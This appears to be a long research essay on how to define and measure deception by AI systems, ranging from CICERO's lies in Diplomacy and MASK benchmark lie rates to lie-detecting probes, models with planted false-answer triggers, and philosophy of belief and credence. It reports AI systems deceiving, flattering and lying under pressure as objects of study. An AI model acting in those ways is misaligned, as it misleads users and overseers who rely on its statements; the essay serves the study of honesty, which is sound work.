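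Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically causing others to hold false beliefs in order to achieve some outcome other than saying what is true. Their definition doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals. Their best-known case is CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy and trained to be largely honest. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised England to defend it there, and then told Germany that England believed the promise. In another game, CICERO's servers went down for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

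This definition is unusually easy to apply to game transcripts, because players act on what they believe and the transcripts record their moves. Park and colleagues also include chatbots that flatter users by agreeing with them and chatbots that repeat common misconceptions, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles can give you arthritis. In those cases, the evidence is mostly what the system wrote. Users plausibly come to believe it, but that is a separate claim, and the definition depends on it.

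A later survey with the same main title, by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), tries to make the functional approach precise. A signaller sends a signal, and a receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if the action benefits or could benefit the signaller, if the action is a rational response to the belief "under some bounded rationality or decision model", and if the belief does not match what the *signaller* believes, even if the receiver's belief is true.

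This definition explicitly requires a model of how the person gets from beliefs to actions, but leaves the choice of model to whoever applies it. It treats the system less consistently. Chen and colleagues say they want to avoid presupposing mental states, but they compare the receiver's belief with the signaller's, which requires knowing what the system believes. For deception over many messages, they instead compare the receiver's beliefs with the facts. A chatbot that is sincerely wrong and benefits from it over a long conversation could therefore count as deceptive overall even though no single message does.

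| Definition | Condition on the system | Condition on the person | What one must know about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues (2023) | Intends to influence her decision; does not believe the proposition | Acts as though a false proposition were true | How she would act if she knew the truth |
| Kenton and colleagues | Benefits from her response | Responds as would be appropriate if a false proposition were true | What the signal means to her and which responses suit that meaning |
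| Park and colleagues | Produces false beliefs as a means to something other than truth | Has a false belief, as part of a regular pattern | What users tend to conclude |
| Chen and colleagues | Gains, or could gain, from her action | Has a belief that differs from the system's and acts on it | Her belief, and how she turns beliefs into actions |

If a definition requires deception to benefit the system, then for a system that learns from human ratings, the deceived person may be the rater, whose false belief raises the score. This case is called deceptive inflation, and it comes up again later in connection with errors in the human model.

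### Manipulation by AI systems

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe four features that a definition of manipulation might use and explain what is hard about each. They don't settle on one definition.

- *Incentive*: changing people increases the system's reward in training. A recommender system, for instance, may earn more if its users become more predictable. But a system can have an incentive and never act on it.
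- *Intent*: we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects its objective. Nobody agrees on how to measure this.
- *Covertness*: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
- *Harm*: she is worse off than she would have been without the influence.

Covertness and harm depend directly on the person. Asking users whether they noticed a system's influence is an unreliable test of covertness, because they can be wrong about how the system works, and asking whether it changed them may prompt them to say yes. Judging harm requires guessing how someone would have developed without the system. For a news feed, it's unclear whether that means a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's, or no feed. Dropping harm and treating all intentional influence as manipulation doesn't work well either, because a maths tutor that changes its students'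 beliefs would then be manipulating them by teaching them.

Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, and note that true statements can be used for both. For example, someone who doesn't want you to board a plane can tell you about real plane crashes that happened recently.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) still defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from the user. Its experiment uses the shift in users' beliefs to judge whether an interface that discloses manipulation helps. This measure makes sense when the researchers have planted the hidden objective themselves, but outside the laboratory a shift in belief could just as well come from a good argument.

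### Almost every message misleads someone about something

One objection to definitions that refer to false beliefs is that a message changes a person's credence in many propositions at once, and some of those changes will nearly always be away from the truth.

Suppose one adult in a hundred is a doctor and one doctor in ten is a surgeon. You tell a friend that your new neighbour is a doctor, and your friend's estimate of the chance that the neighbour is a surgeon rises from one in a thousand to one in ten. The neighbour is a dermatologist, so your true and helpful remark has raised that estimate a hundredfold, away from the truth. If any shift in belief away from the truth counts as deception, your remark deceived your friend.

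Requiring the speaker to do this *knowingly* doesn't help much. You could have foreseen the effect if you had thought about it, and a highly capable AI system could foresee many such effects for almost anything it says. But we can't require that the target be misled about everything, because then nobody would ever be deceived.

A definition has to say which propositions count. The simplest way is to name them in advance, as Ward and colleagues do when they define deceiving someone about a particular proposition. *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, by Thormann, quotes a similar definition by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, under which a statement is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move the addressee's beliefs about that question away from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions", with all the relevant information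 and enough time to think. This handles the dermatologist example as long as nobody asks about surgeons. But someone has to choose the questions, and if the developer chooses them before release, a system can mislead its users about everything else without counting as deceptive.

Another way is to add up the changes in the person's beliefs and ask whether they ended up closer to the truth overall, as measures of belief misalignment do for a chosen set of facts. The facts have to be weighted by how much they matter to the person. Your friend may not care what kind of doctor the neighbour is, unless she has a torn ligament and is about to ask the neighbour for help. Adding up the changes also means that a lie doesn't count as deception if it happens to correct a larger mistake, which some people would welcome and others would resent.

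Ward and colleagues' test offers a third option, perhaps the most natural, because it ignores beliefs that don't affect what the person does. Your friend with healthy knees behaves the same way towards a surgeon and a dermatologist. But which beliefs affect behaviour varies from person to person, so we need a model of the person to choose the propositions, even before measuring any beliefs.

People usually judge deception by motive instead. One physics teacher tells a class that electrons circle the nucleus like planets, to prepare them for the real theory. Another tells a class the same thing to win an argument with a colleague. Both classes come away with the same false picture, but most of us would accuse only the second teacher of deception.

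Developers' rules also rely on motive. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, Claude should basically never lie or actively deceive anyone. Its definition of deception included false impressions that Claude intentionally creates with technically true statements or selective framing. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, the assistant should not mislead users, whether by stating untruths or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. The word "materially" is how OpenAI handles the dermatologist case. A tester applying OpenAI's rule must know what the user already understands and which omissions would matter to her, and a tester applying Anthropic's must work out what impression a selective framing leaves.

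### Looking only at the system

Given these difficulties, researchers might leave out the person's beliefs and test only whether the system says what it believes. This test needs no survey of users, and its result is the same whoever the reader is. A developer can run it on thousands of conversations before releasing a model.

*Telling FIBS* describes a test of this kind, which looks for knowing falsehoods in a model's final reply. Apart from what a model must have learned in training, the researchers accept two sorts of evidence about what it believes:

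1. The conversation itself contains clear evidence, as when a tool has just reported a result and the model then misreports it.
2. The model gives one answer under some pressure or incentive, and the opposite answer when experimenters change the prompt just enough to remove it.

When the evidence is in the conversation, anyone can spot the falsehood by reading it. Otherwise, spotting it requires knowing something about the model. Researchers trained two versions of a model that both deny having a certain hidden goal. One has the goal and is lying, and the other is telling the truth. Their denials don't show which one is lying, but a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could tell the two apart almost perfectly.

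Here the same denial is a lie from one speaker and the truth from another. On Pavel's train, "To Pinsk" deceived one passenger and informed another because the hearers differed, not the speaker. A method that reads the system's internal activity can tell the two denials apart, but it would classify "To Pinsk" the same way for both passengers.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known honesty test of this type. Each of the test's 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The model first gets a prompt that pressures it to say something false. Then the researchers ask neutrally about the same proposition three times. If the proposition has a yes-or-no answer, they also ask two more indirect questions. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. A second model identifies which version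 of the proposition each reply commits to, and a program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief. People who labelled 150 examples by hand agreed with the automated result 86.4% of the time.

The early-2025 models in the test lied on between 26.6% of examples (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2). These models are long out of date, but the results still bear on how to test for lying. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power gave more accurate answers to neutral questions (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). A test that only compared the models' statements with the facts would have mixed up these two trends.

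Ren and colleagues define lying as stating something other than what one believes *with the intent* that a receiver should believe it. The only beliefs that enter their score are the model's. They build the intent into the scenarios instead of checking it, by putting the model in positions where its answer could plausibly mislead someone.

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidently Deceptive* that models' own ratings of their answers can help detect deception. They had models rate separately how likely an answer was to be true and how firmly they could defend it. Models tended to rate their deceptive answers as unlikely to be true but still defensible. Low truth ratings identified deceptive answers with a score of up to 0.99 when the researchers had told the model to lie and 0.89 when they hadn't (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But models with a planted trigger that made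 them answer falsely sometimes rated their false answers as likely to be true, so the method can miss deception that someone has deliberately planted.

In the part of the study that involved people, readers compared pairs of deceptive answers. In 78% of comparisons, they said they would be more likely to follow the answer that the model had rated as easier to defend. So two answers that a lie detector flags alike may affect readers quite differently.

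### What a test for lies leaves out

The problem with leaving out the person's beliefs is clearest when a model misleads people without lying. A model that never asserts what it believes to be false would do perfectly on a test for lying, but it can still palter, which means misleading people with true statements. It can tell a nervous traveller about plane crashes, or list only three of four side effects. MASK, like *Telling FIBS*, leaves out such cases. It measures only what it calls lies of commission, not lies of omission.

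A test of this kind also passes a model that is sincerely wrong. Thormann gives the example of a model that has learned from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji, when there isn't one. The model tells a user that the emoji exists, links to a forum as evidence, and convinces her. No lie detector should go off. Under Tarsney's definition, the statement is deceptive because it leaves the user further from what she would believe with full information, but Thormann considers it a mere error.

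Thormann wants a definition that separates errors from strategic deception without assuming that machines have minds. It relies on *generalized* beliefs and desires, which are internal states whose function is to jointly produce behaviour. A system with a given belief and desire tends to bring about what it desires if what it believes is true. The states must also be able to combine in different ways to produce different behaviour. A table doesn't qualify because it can't behave differently, but a thermostat does because its reading and its target temperature can vary independently, though all it can "believe" or "desire" is that the temperature has some value.

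On this account, a system strategically deceives a target if three conditions hold. First, its behaviour causes the target to believe a false claim or keeps the target from learning the truth. Second, the system has the generalized belief that the claim is false. Third, it behaves this way because it wants the target to believe the claim and believes that the behaviour will have this effect.

Thormann is mainly interested in the system's internals, but the definition still includes the target's false belief. Without that condition, it describes what Thormann calls *attempted* strategic deception, which is worth catching and which a regulator might sensibly ban. The remaining conditions still require the system to have a view of what its target believes and how the target will react, so the system itself must have a model of the human. A thermostat has no such view, so it can't deceive anyone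 on this definition.

A developer's promise that a model will never try to mislead its users doesn't guarantee that they won't be misled. If the model repeats forum myths in good faith, all its users may come to believe, falsely, that a seahorse emoji exists, and the developer will still have kept the promise.

### Why labelling lies is hard anyway

Deception is still hard to identify when the definition leaves out the person's beliefs. To test a deception detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue that researchers don't have enough of these examples, for three main reasons.

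Behaviour can look strategic when it is a reflex. An opossum plays dead without any theory about predators. A dog whines at the door, and its owner lets it out, thinking it needs the toilet, but it plays in the garden instead. The dog may be exploiting the owner's belief, or may just have learned that whining opens doors. Similarly, a model that developers have trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably not trying to get Alice to believe anything.

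*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives an extreme example of this with a system that flips two coins. The first determines whether it announces that it will trade on insider information, and the second whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time it announces that it will trade and will not admit it, so anyone judging by outputs alone would mistake it for a schemer.

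Role-play causes a different problem, which affects MASK directly. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who guards classified documents beneath the White House and has an incident to hide. The President comes to inspect and asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, and described its ramrod posture and steady voice. MASK would score this as a lie, but it reads like a short story. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to meet such prompts in real use, the larger and newer ones found most of the MASK scenarios unconvincing. When asked who had written the prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. Ren and colleagues had tried to avoid obvious fiction, but a scenario that seems realistic to its writers may not seem so to a model.

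The third problem is that a prompt can change what the model believes. When its instructions said it was Qwen, a model from another company, Gemini kept saying so under ordinary questioning. Instructions to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. The first prompt may have convinced Gemini that it was Qwen, in which case its answer was sincere. A researcher who had established beforehand that Gemini "knows" it is Gemini would have recorded that answer as a lie. Studying knowing falsehoods instead of deception doesn't remove any of these difficulties, because researchers still have to determine what the model believes in that context while it says something else.

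Smith and colleagues suggest testing the dog by seeing what it does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, it has probably learned a habit. If it gives up or tries something else, it may be keeping track of what the owner believes. They recommend testing language models in much the same way, by changing the situation slightly and watching whether the behaviour changes too. To test for deception, the change has to be in the state of mind of the person the model is talking to, or at least in what the model takes it to be.

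## People who neither clearly believe nor disbelieve

Most of the definitions covered so far require the target to have a false belief, which assumes that there is a fact about whether she has it. The philosopher Schwitzgebel (2001) argues that sometimes there isn't. A person can be in what he calls an "in-between state of belief", where it is not quite accurate to say either that she believes something or that she doesn't.

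One of his examples is Ellen, who studied Spanish for four years at school and will readily agree that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. But she has come across words like *anarquista*, which is masculine when the anarchist is a man, and she uses them correctly. Another is Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it over lunch with a friend, but when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she sees through his denials.

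According to Schwitzgebel, we could know everything about how Ellen talks, acts and feels and still be unable to say simply that she believes the rule or that she doesn't. He also denies that she has a middling credence of, say, 0.6, because someone with that credence is unsure, as one might be about an election. Ellen is quite confident of the rule in most situations and quite confident of the opposite in others.

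### Belief as a pattern

*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) treats belief as a pattern of dispositions rather than a yes-or-no state. We associate each belief with a cluster of dispositions. Someone who believes that there is beer in her fridge will tend to say so, look there when she wants a beer, feel surprised if she finds none, and conclude that there is beer in the house. A person has a belief if she matches its cluster closely enough and in the right respects. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, and which ones matter depends on why we are asking. We can say that Ellen believes the rule about Spanish nouns if we want to know which side she would take in a debate about them, but not if we want to know whether she will make embarrassing mistakes in Madrid.

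Some mismatches with the typical pattern for a belief don't count against having it. Joe knows that he has beer but is too stingy to offer a guest any, which is no reason to doubt that he believes it's there. Schwitzgebel calls this an excused deviation. He gives no rule for identifying excuses, but an excuse typically leaves the rest of the pattern intact. Once the guest has gone home, Joe behaves like anyone else who believes they have beer.

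The account matters most when people's behaviour conflicts with what they say. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. Yet black students never look bright to her on the first day of class, and a good essay from one of them surprises her. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler would decide what she believes by her considered judgement, because it responds to evidence, while David Hunter would decide by her spontaneous behaviour. Schwitzgebel thinks both sides leave out half of what belief is. He compares Juliet to a computer that is stable except just after a print job. A friend who wants to print her dissertation on it should hear that it's unstable, but the careful answer is to say when it crashes.

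Suppose Marta asks a shopping assistant whether a stain remover is safe on wool. The assistant says yes, which is false. Marta tells her flatmate that it is safe. The flatmate offers her an even £10 bet on that, and Marta declines. But that evening she uses the stain remover on a wool jumper.

On Schwitzgebel's account, what Marta says and how she does her laundry fit the belief that the stain remover is safe, but her refusal to bet doesn't. If she never gambles, the refusal is excused and she believes it is safe. If she refused because she had doubts, we need to know more, such as whether she would use it on her best coat and whether a hole in the jumper would surprise her. If the answers conflict, she is in between believing and not believing, and no further fact will settle whether the assistant gave her a false belief.

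### Two ways to get the fact back

In *"In-Between Believing" and Degrees of Belief*, Rowbottom (2007) replies that credences can handle such cases. His example is Antonio, who feels sure that God exists when a child is born and finds the idea foolish when the church gossips invade his house. Rowbottom objects that the strength of a feeling is not the strength of a belief. Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that nobody feels strongly about things he takes for granted, and so proposed to measure belief by betting. Credence also depends on background information, so the same person's credence can be near 1 in one situation and near 0 in another. An in-between believer may just be someone whose credence is very sensitive to context.

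Schwitzgebel answers by asking what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about something else. People don't lose their beliefs when they turn to another topic, so she must have some general attitude, and an account based on shifting credences seems to leave it out. Rowbottom replies in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* that credences need to shift only when something triggers them, so Juliet may well have a settled credence while she mows. The trigger can be new information or a mood. Rowbottom claims only that shifting may explain some of these cases.

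Credences explain Marta's behaviour rather well. Her credence that the stain remover is safe might be 0.8 until her flatmate offers the bet, and 0.45 afterwards, because she wonders what her flatmate knows. At 0.45, she would lose money on average by taking an even bet that it is safe. Suppose, though, that a clean jumper is worth £30 to her, a stained one £10 and a ruined one nothing. Using the stain remover is then worth 0.45 × £30 = £13.50 on average, more than the £10 from leaving the stain alone. So she can coherently refuse the bet and still use the stain remover. But her credence was above 0.5 before the offer and below it afterwards, so a definition that depends on whether she has a false belief still needs to specify a time.

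Other critics defend *representationalism*, which *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) describes as probably the dominant model of belief in recent philosophy. On this view, to believe something is to have a mental representation with that content, stored and used in the right way. Schwitzgebel objects that this invites a yes-or-no answer where there may be none. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, respond that people store beliefs in separate fragments, which can contradict each other. On their account, Juliet has both an egalitarian belief, which she draws on when she speaks and plans, and a racist one, which she draws on in quick reactions. They say such cases look indeterminate only because the descriptions omit details, some of which experiments could supply. For example, people should judge a statement faster if they have stored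 it than if they must infer it.

Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, add that Schwitzgebel's examples are of different kinds. Someone who needs prompting to remember an old friend's name still has the belief but has trouble recalling it. Antonio has two contradictory beliefs. Ben, who reads that a bridge has closed and drives towards it the next morning, may be following a habit.

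On the representationalist view, Marta may have stored both the assistant's claim and her mother's warning that strong cleaners ruin wool. She repeated the claim to her flatmate and remembered the warning when money was at stake. If so, she has the false belief and a true one that conflicts with it. That is a definite answer, but we might need laboratory tests to get it, and it would be the same even if the false claim hardly ever influenced what she did.

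Schwitzgebel responds that storing a representation isn't enough for belief. Our early visual system contains representations that nobody would call beliefs. A belief has to connect with the rest of a person's thinking, and the connection can be partial. This seems right, so representationalists face in-between cases too, though perhaps fewer.

### Deception by degrees

A definition of deception could ask how confident the target became in the falsehood instead of whether she believes it. This idea grew out of a dispute about what Roy Sorensen calls *knowledge-lies*, which aim to stop someone from knowing the truth without getting her to believe the falsehood. Suppose a suspect's brother tells a detective, "He was at home with me." He doesn't expect her to believe him, but he hopes to leave her less than certain of the truth. Sorensen says that this lie is not meant to deceive. Julia Staffel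 and Don Fallis reply that the interesting cases do involve deception, because the detective's confidence in a falsehood rises, perhaps from 0.02 to 0.15, even if she never believes it.

*Knowledge-lies re-examined* defends a different account, in which the liar aims to make the listener stop trusting anyone's testimony on the question, as one would in a room full of obvious liars. The detective's credence in the falsehood might then not change at all. A guarantee that limited only increases in confidence would miss this case, unless it compared her credence with the credence she would have had after hearing honest witnesses.

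Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, defines lying in terms of credences, or degrees of belief. He proposes that a lie must be something the speaker expects to cause *epistemic damage*, an increase in the listener's inaccuracy, if the listener trusts it. The speaker need not believe that it is false. Krauss argues that requiring this belief would be like defining theft as taking at least $100 of someone's property, and then having to explain why taking $40 is so different.

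In his main example, a speaker has a credence of 0.51 in a statement, and her listener has a credence of 0.5. She asserts it without qualification and expects him to move to 0.8. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared distance between a credence and the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Given her credence, she expects his inaccuracy to rise from 0.25 to 0.51 × 0.2² + 0.49 × 0.8² ≈ 0.33. So she expects to make his credence less accurate, even though she thinks the statement is slightly more likely to be true than false.

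Benton (2018), in *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence*, gives counterexamples:

- A speaker is certain that a statement is false and makes it to someone who is already certain that it's true. This is plainly a lie, but the listener can't become any less accurate, so Krauss's condition fails.
- Speaker and listener both have a credence of 0.8 in a statement. The speaker asserts it, expecting to raise the listener's credence a little. She is trying to tell the truth, but by her own lights he moves away from the best credence, which is 0.8, so Krauss's account makes her blameworthy in the same way as a liar.

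Marsili, in *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, prefers to say that people lie when they assert something they think more likely false than true. On that view, Krauss's speaker, who is 0.51 confident that their statement is true, isn't lying. But Marsili treats trying to deceive as a separate matter, and he keeps expected damage as a measure of what is wrong with it. He thinks Benton's cases show that this measure needs refining.

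A guarantee of non-deception is about what happens to the listener. *Lying, more or less*, by Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer, accordingly measures actual epistemic damage, meaning how much more confident in falsehoods a listener becomes. Benton's cases are a problem for this measure, because a listener who is already certain of a falsehood scores zero damage however often the system repeats it. The measure therefore has to include what she would have believed if the system had corrected her. The definition must also specify whether to measure her error against the chance of an event or against whether it happens. Suppose rain has a 70% chance and an assistant says flatly that it will rain. A user who moves from 0.7 to 0.95 has become overconfident, but if it does rain, she has also moved closer to the truth.

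### One message, two readers

Suppose the assistant gives Ines and Omar the same false answer about wool. Ines's credence that the stain remover is safe rises from 0.45 to 0.55, and Omar's rises from 0.10 to 0.40. Both value their jumpers as Marta does, so using the stain remover makes sense for them whenever their credence is above one third.

| Rule | Ines (0.45 to 0.55) | Omar (0.10 to 0.40) |
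|---|---|---|
| Belief starts at 0.5 | Deceived | Not deceived |
| Distance moved from the truth | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Increase in squared distance | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Begins to act on the falsehood | No, she would have used it anyway | Yes |

A *threshold* is the easiest rule to state and the closest to ordinary talk, because it lets us say how many people the system deceived. But with a threshold of 0.5, Omar doesn't count as deceived, even though his credence quadrupled. A developer could satisfy the rule with a system that raised every user's credence from 0.05 to 0.49. The choice of 0.5 is also arbitrary. With a threshold of 0.35, Omar would count and Ines wouldn't, because her credence was already above 0.35 to begin with.

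A *distance* measure captures the change in Omar's belief and gives small effects small weight. By simple distance, the message was three times as bad for him as for Ines, but by squared distance it was only one and a half times as bad. The choice of distance can even change who was affected more. If Omar had stopped at 0.25, he would have moved further than Ines by simple distance (0.15 against 0.10), but his squared distance would have risen by only about 0.05, half as much as hers. As in the dermatologist's case, whoever writes the definition must still decide which propositions matter, and must also set a limit.

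Ward and colleagues use a test called *acceptance in action* in their causal games. Omar counts as deceived under this test because he now uses the stain remover and wouldn't if he knew the truth, while Ines doesn't because the message didn't change what she does. As with the attacker in the war game, the result depends on what the reader has at stake, so the same shift might not count as deception if Omar's jumper were cashmere. The definition also has to name the action, since Marta treated the stain remover as safe when doing laundry but unsafe when betting.

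A definition can also avoid choosing one reading of "believes" and count people as deceived only if *every* reasonable reading gives that result. This is fair if the purpose is to accuse someone, because the accused could not escape the charge by disputing what the word means. But here it counts neither reader, since the threshold excludes Omar and the test of action excludes Ines. The developer could report no deception even though the same false answer misled them both. For a guarantee, it is more cautious to count people as deceived if *any* reasonable reading gives that result. That rule includes Ines and Omar, but also many users who would be surprised to hear that anyone had deceived them.

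### Whether a vague edge ruins a guarantee

Many claims about what people believe are clearly true or false, even though some people are in-between believers. Tumulty (2014), in *Managing Mismatch Between Belief and Behavior*, argues that some claims about what people believe are neither true nor false, but stresses that many are flatly true, such as the claim that Michelle Obama believes her husband was born in Hawaii. Similarly, a man of five foot eleven may be neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, but we can still count the men over six foot six.

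Suppose that of 1,000 people who use the assistant, 20 clearly come to believe something false because of it, 920 clearly don't, and 60 are in between. The rate of deception is then between 2% and 8%, depending on how many of the 60 we count as believing it. However we count them, a promise to keep the rate below 10% is kept and a promise to keep it below 1% is broken. The count only matters for a promised limit between 2% and 8%, such as 5%. The developer can handle this honestly by publishing both numbers.

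The guarantee is in more danger when most of the affected people are in between, and a system could cause this. If its developers train it to avoid giving people clear false beliefs, but it still gains from their purchases, its best strategy might be to give hints that leave buyers half-persuaded. A simulation by Trpin and colleagues suggests that half-truths can also keep misleading people for longer. In their model, a magician picks one of eleven coins with different biases and flips it repeatedly, while giving the player misleading predictions. The player updates both her beliefs about the coin and her trust in the magician. She soon stops trusting him if he lies outright. Predictions that he merely thinks are more likely false than true come true often enough for her to keep some trust in him, and they damage her beliefs more in the long run. Testing only for clear false beliefs after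 each message could miss much of this, so for systems that talk to the same people for months, a limit on total distance seems safer than a threshold.

Even a limit on distance needs a credence to start from, and people like Geraldine may have one credence at lunch and another at two in the morning. A developer can specify which one the guarantee covers. The best choice is usually the person's credence when she acts on what the system told her. Marta's credence was 0.8 when she talked to her flatmate and 0.45 when she picked up the bottle.

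## Measuring what people believe

Marta's credences in the stain remover, 0.8 and later 0.45, are made up. Checking a human model against real users requires finding out their credences, and the only evidence is what they do and report.

### Inferring beliefs from bets

Economists traditionally infer people's beliefs from their choices, because choices show which beliefs people are prepared to act on. Suppose Rosa will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow. The natural conclusion is that she thinks rain is 30% likely.

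That follows only if a dollar is worth as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one. But suppose Rosa sells umbrellas. On wet days she already has plenty of money, so an extra dollar is worth only two sevenths as much to her as on a dry day. If she thinks rain is 60% likely, and we count a dry-day dollar as 1:

- value of the ticket: 0.6 × 2/7 ≈ 0.171
- value of a dollar she is certain to have: 0.6 × 2/7 + 0.4 × 1 ≈ 0.571
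- highest price she would pay: 0.171 / 0.571 = 0.30 dollars

More small bets on rain won't show which account of Rosa is right, because both predict the same choice in every one. Her choices depend only on her credence in each kind of weather multiplied by what a dollar is worth to her in that weather, and the ratio of these products, wet to dry, is 3 to 7 on both accounts. A credence of 0.9 in rain would also fit if a dollar were worth 1/21 as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one.

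Economists have known about this problem, called *state-dependent utility*, for decades. According to *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025), Leonard Savage, a founder of the theory behind these methods, admitted that the problem was serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

Bets are most misleading as a measure of belief when the person cares about the outcome. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) discusses a surgeon, Mr Smith, whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. She wants his expert opinion, and a decision theorist tries to infer it from his bets. He thinks her chances are even. If he would enjoy money half as much without her, he will bet as though she had a two-thirds chance of surviving. If nothing would matter to him without her, he will bet as though she were certain to live. People often ask AI systems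 about things they care about, such as their health or savings.

Bets can still show how much a message changed someone's belief. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells Rosa that a storm is coming, and the most she will pay for the ticket rises from 30 to 50 cents. If a dollar on a wet day is worth as much to her as before, her odds on rain have gone up by a factor of 7/3, whichever account of her is right. But her credence may have gone from 0.30 to 0.50 or from 0.60 to 0.78. So we can't tell from the prices whether the chatbot gave her a false belief or strengthened one she already had.

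Tsakas proposes a way to recover the credence itself, by asking about something else that the person has no stake in. A woman's husband is paralysed and may or may not recover. Her bets on his recovery are unreliable because money would mean more to her if he were well. Now suppose he is in a drug trial where a coin toss decided whether he got the drug or a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he got, so she has no reason to distort her answers to these questions:

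- If he recovers, how likely is it that he got the drug? She says 0.8.
- If he doesn't, how likely is it that he got the drug? She says 0.4.

She knows that the overall chance that he gets the drug is 0.5, so her credence *r* in his recovery must satisfy 0.8*r* + 0.4(1 − *r*) = 0.5, which gives *r* = 0.25. A fifth of that 0.25, or 0.05, is her credence that he gets the placebo and recovers. Half of all patients get the placebo, so her credence that he will recover without the drug is 0.05 / 0.5 = 10%, which is what she believed before she heard of the trial.

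The method still needs assumptions, such as that she thinks a placebo makes no difference, but these are easier to defend than assuming she doesn't care whether her husband recovers. She also has to answer questions about conditional probability sensibly, which would be hard for most chatbot users.

### When people also make mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the assumption, made for Rosa, that the person reasons well. It describes a person by a *reward function*, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, which is everything that leads from her wants to her actions, including her biases. Even an observer who knew exactly what she would do in every situation couldn't work out what she wants, because any reward function fits her behaviour if we combine it with a planner that produces that behaviour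 whatever the reward function is.

Marta put stain remover on her wool jumper. She may have wanted to clean it and thought the product was safe, or wanted to ruin it and thought the product was harmful. She may also have wanted nothing in particular and acted out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. "She wants to do exactly what she does" adds almost nothing to that, so it is among the simplest. Reversing both what she wants and how she pursues it makes an explanation hardly any longer. The sensible explanation is probably more complicated than the silly ones, since it must specify which biases she has and how strong each one is.

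*Normative assumptions* make an answer possible again. These are assumptions about what people want or what counts as reasoning well, and nobody can derive them from behaviour alone. For example, one might assume that people generally want their clothes intact. A common assumption in machine learning is that people choose better options more often than worse ones, but it gives wrong answers when people repeatedly make the same mistake.

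People guess each other's wants and beliefs all the time, and their guesses often agree, so they must share many of the assumptions behind those guesses. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because nobody will seriously suggest that Marta wanted to ruin her jumper. The difficulty is with cases that have several ordinary explanations. A man who buys a memory supplement on a chatbot's advice may have believed the chatbot, or he may have wanted to stop his wife nagging him. If an auditor's assumptions decide which, they belong in the guarantee's list of assumptions. (Systems that learn from human feedback face the same ambiguity.)

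### Paying people to be honest

When asked what they believe, people may answer carelessly or say what suits them. Economists therefore often pay people for accuracy using a *proper scoring rule*, which gives them their highest expected score when they report their true credence.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested a popular rule of this kind. A computer picks a red or a blue urn, and a participant reports a probability *q* that it picked the red one. The participant then wins $8 with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the urn is red, and 1 − *q*² if it is blue. Someone whose true credence in red is 0.8 has an 84% chance of winning if they report 0.8, and an 80% chance if they report 1.

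| Reported probability of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Misreporting a credence *p* as *q* always lowers the overall chance of winning by (*q* − *p*)². Honest reporting therefore gives the best overall chance, but small misreports lower it very little. Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 lowers it by one percentage point, and raises the chance of winning if the less likely outcome occurs from 36% to 51%. A cautious person might well prefer to report 0.7.

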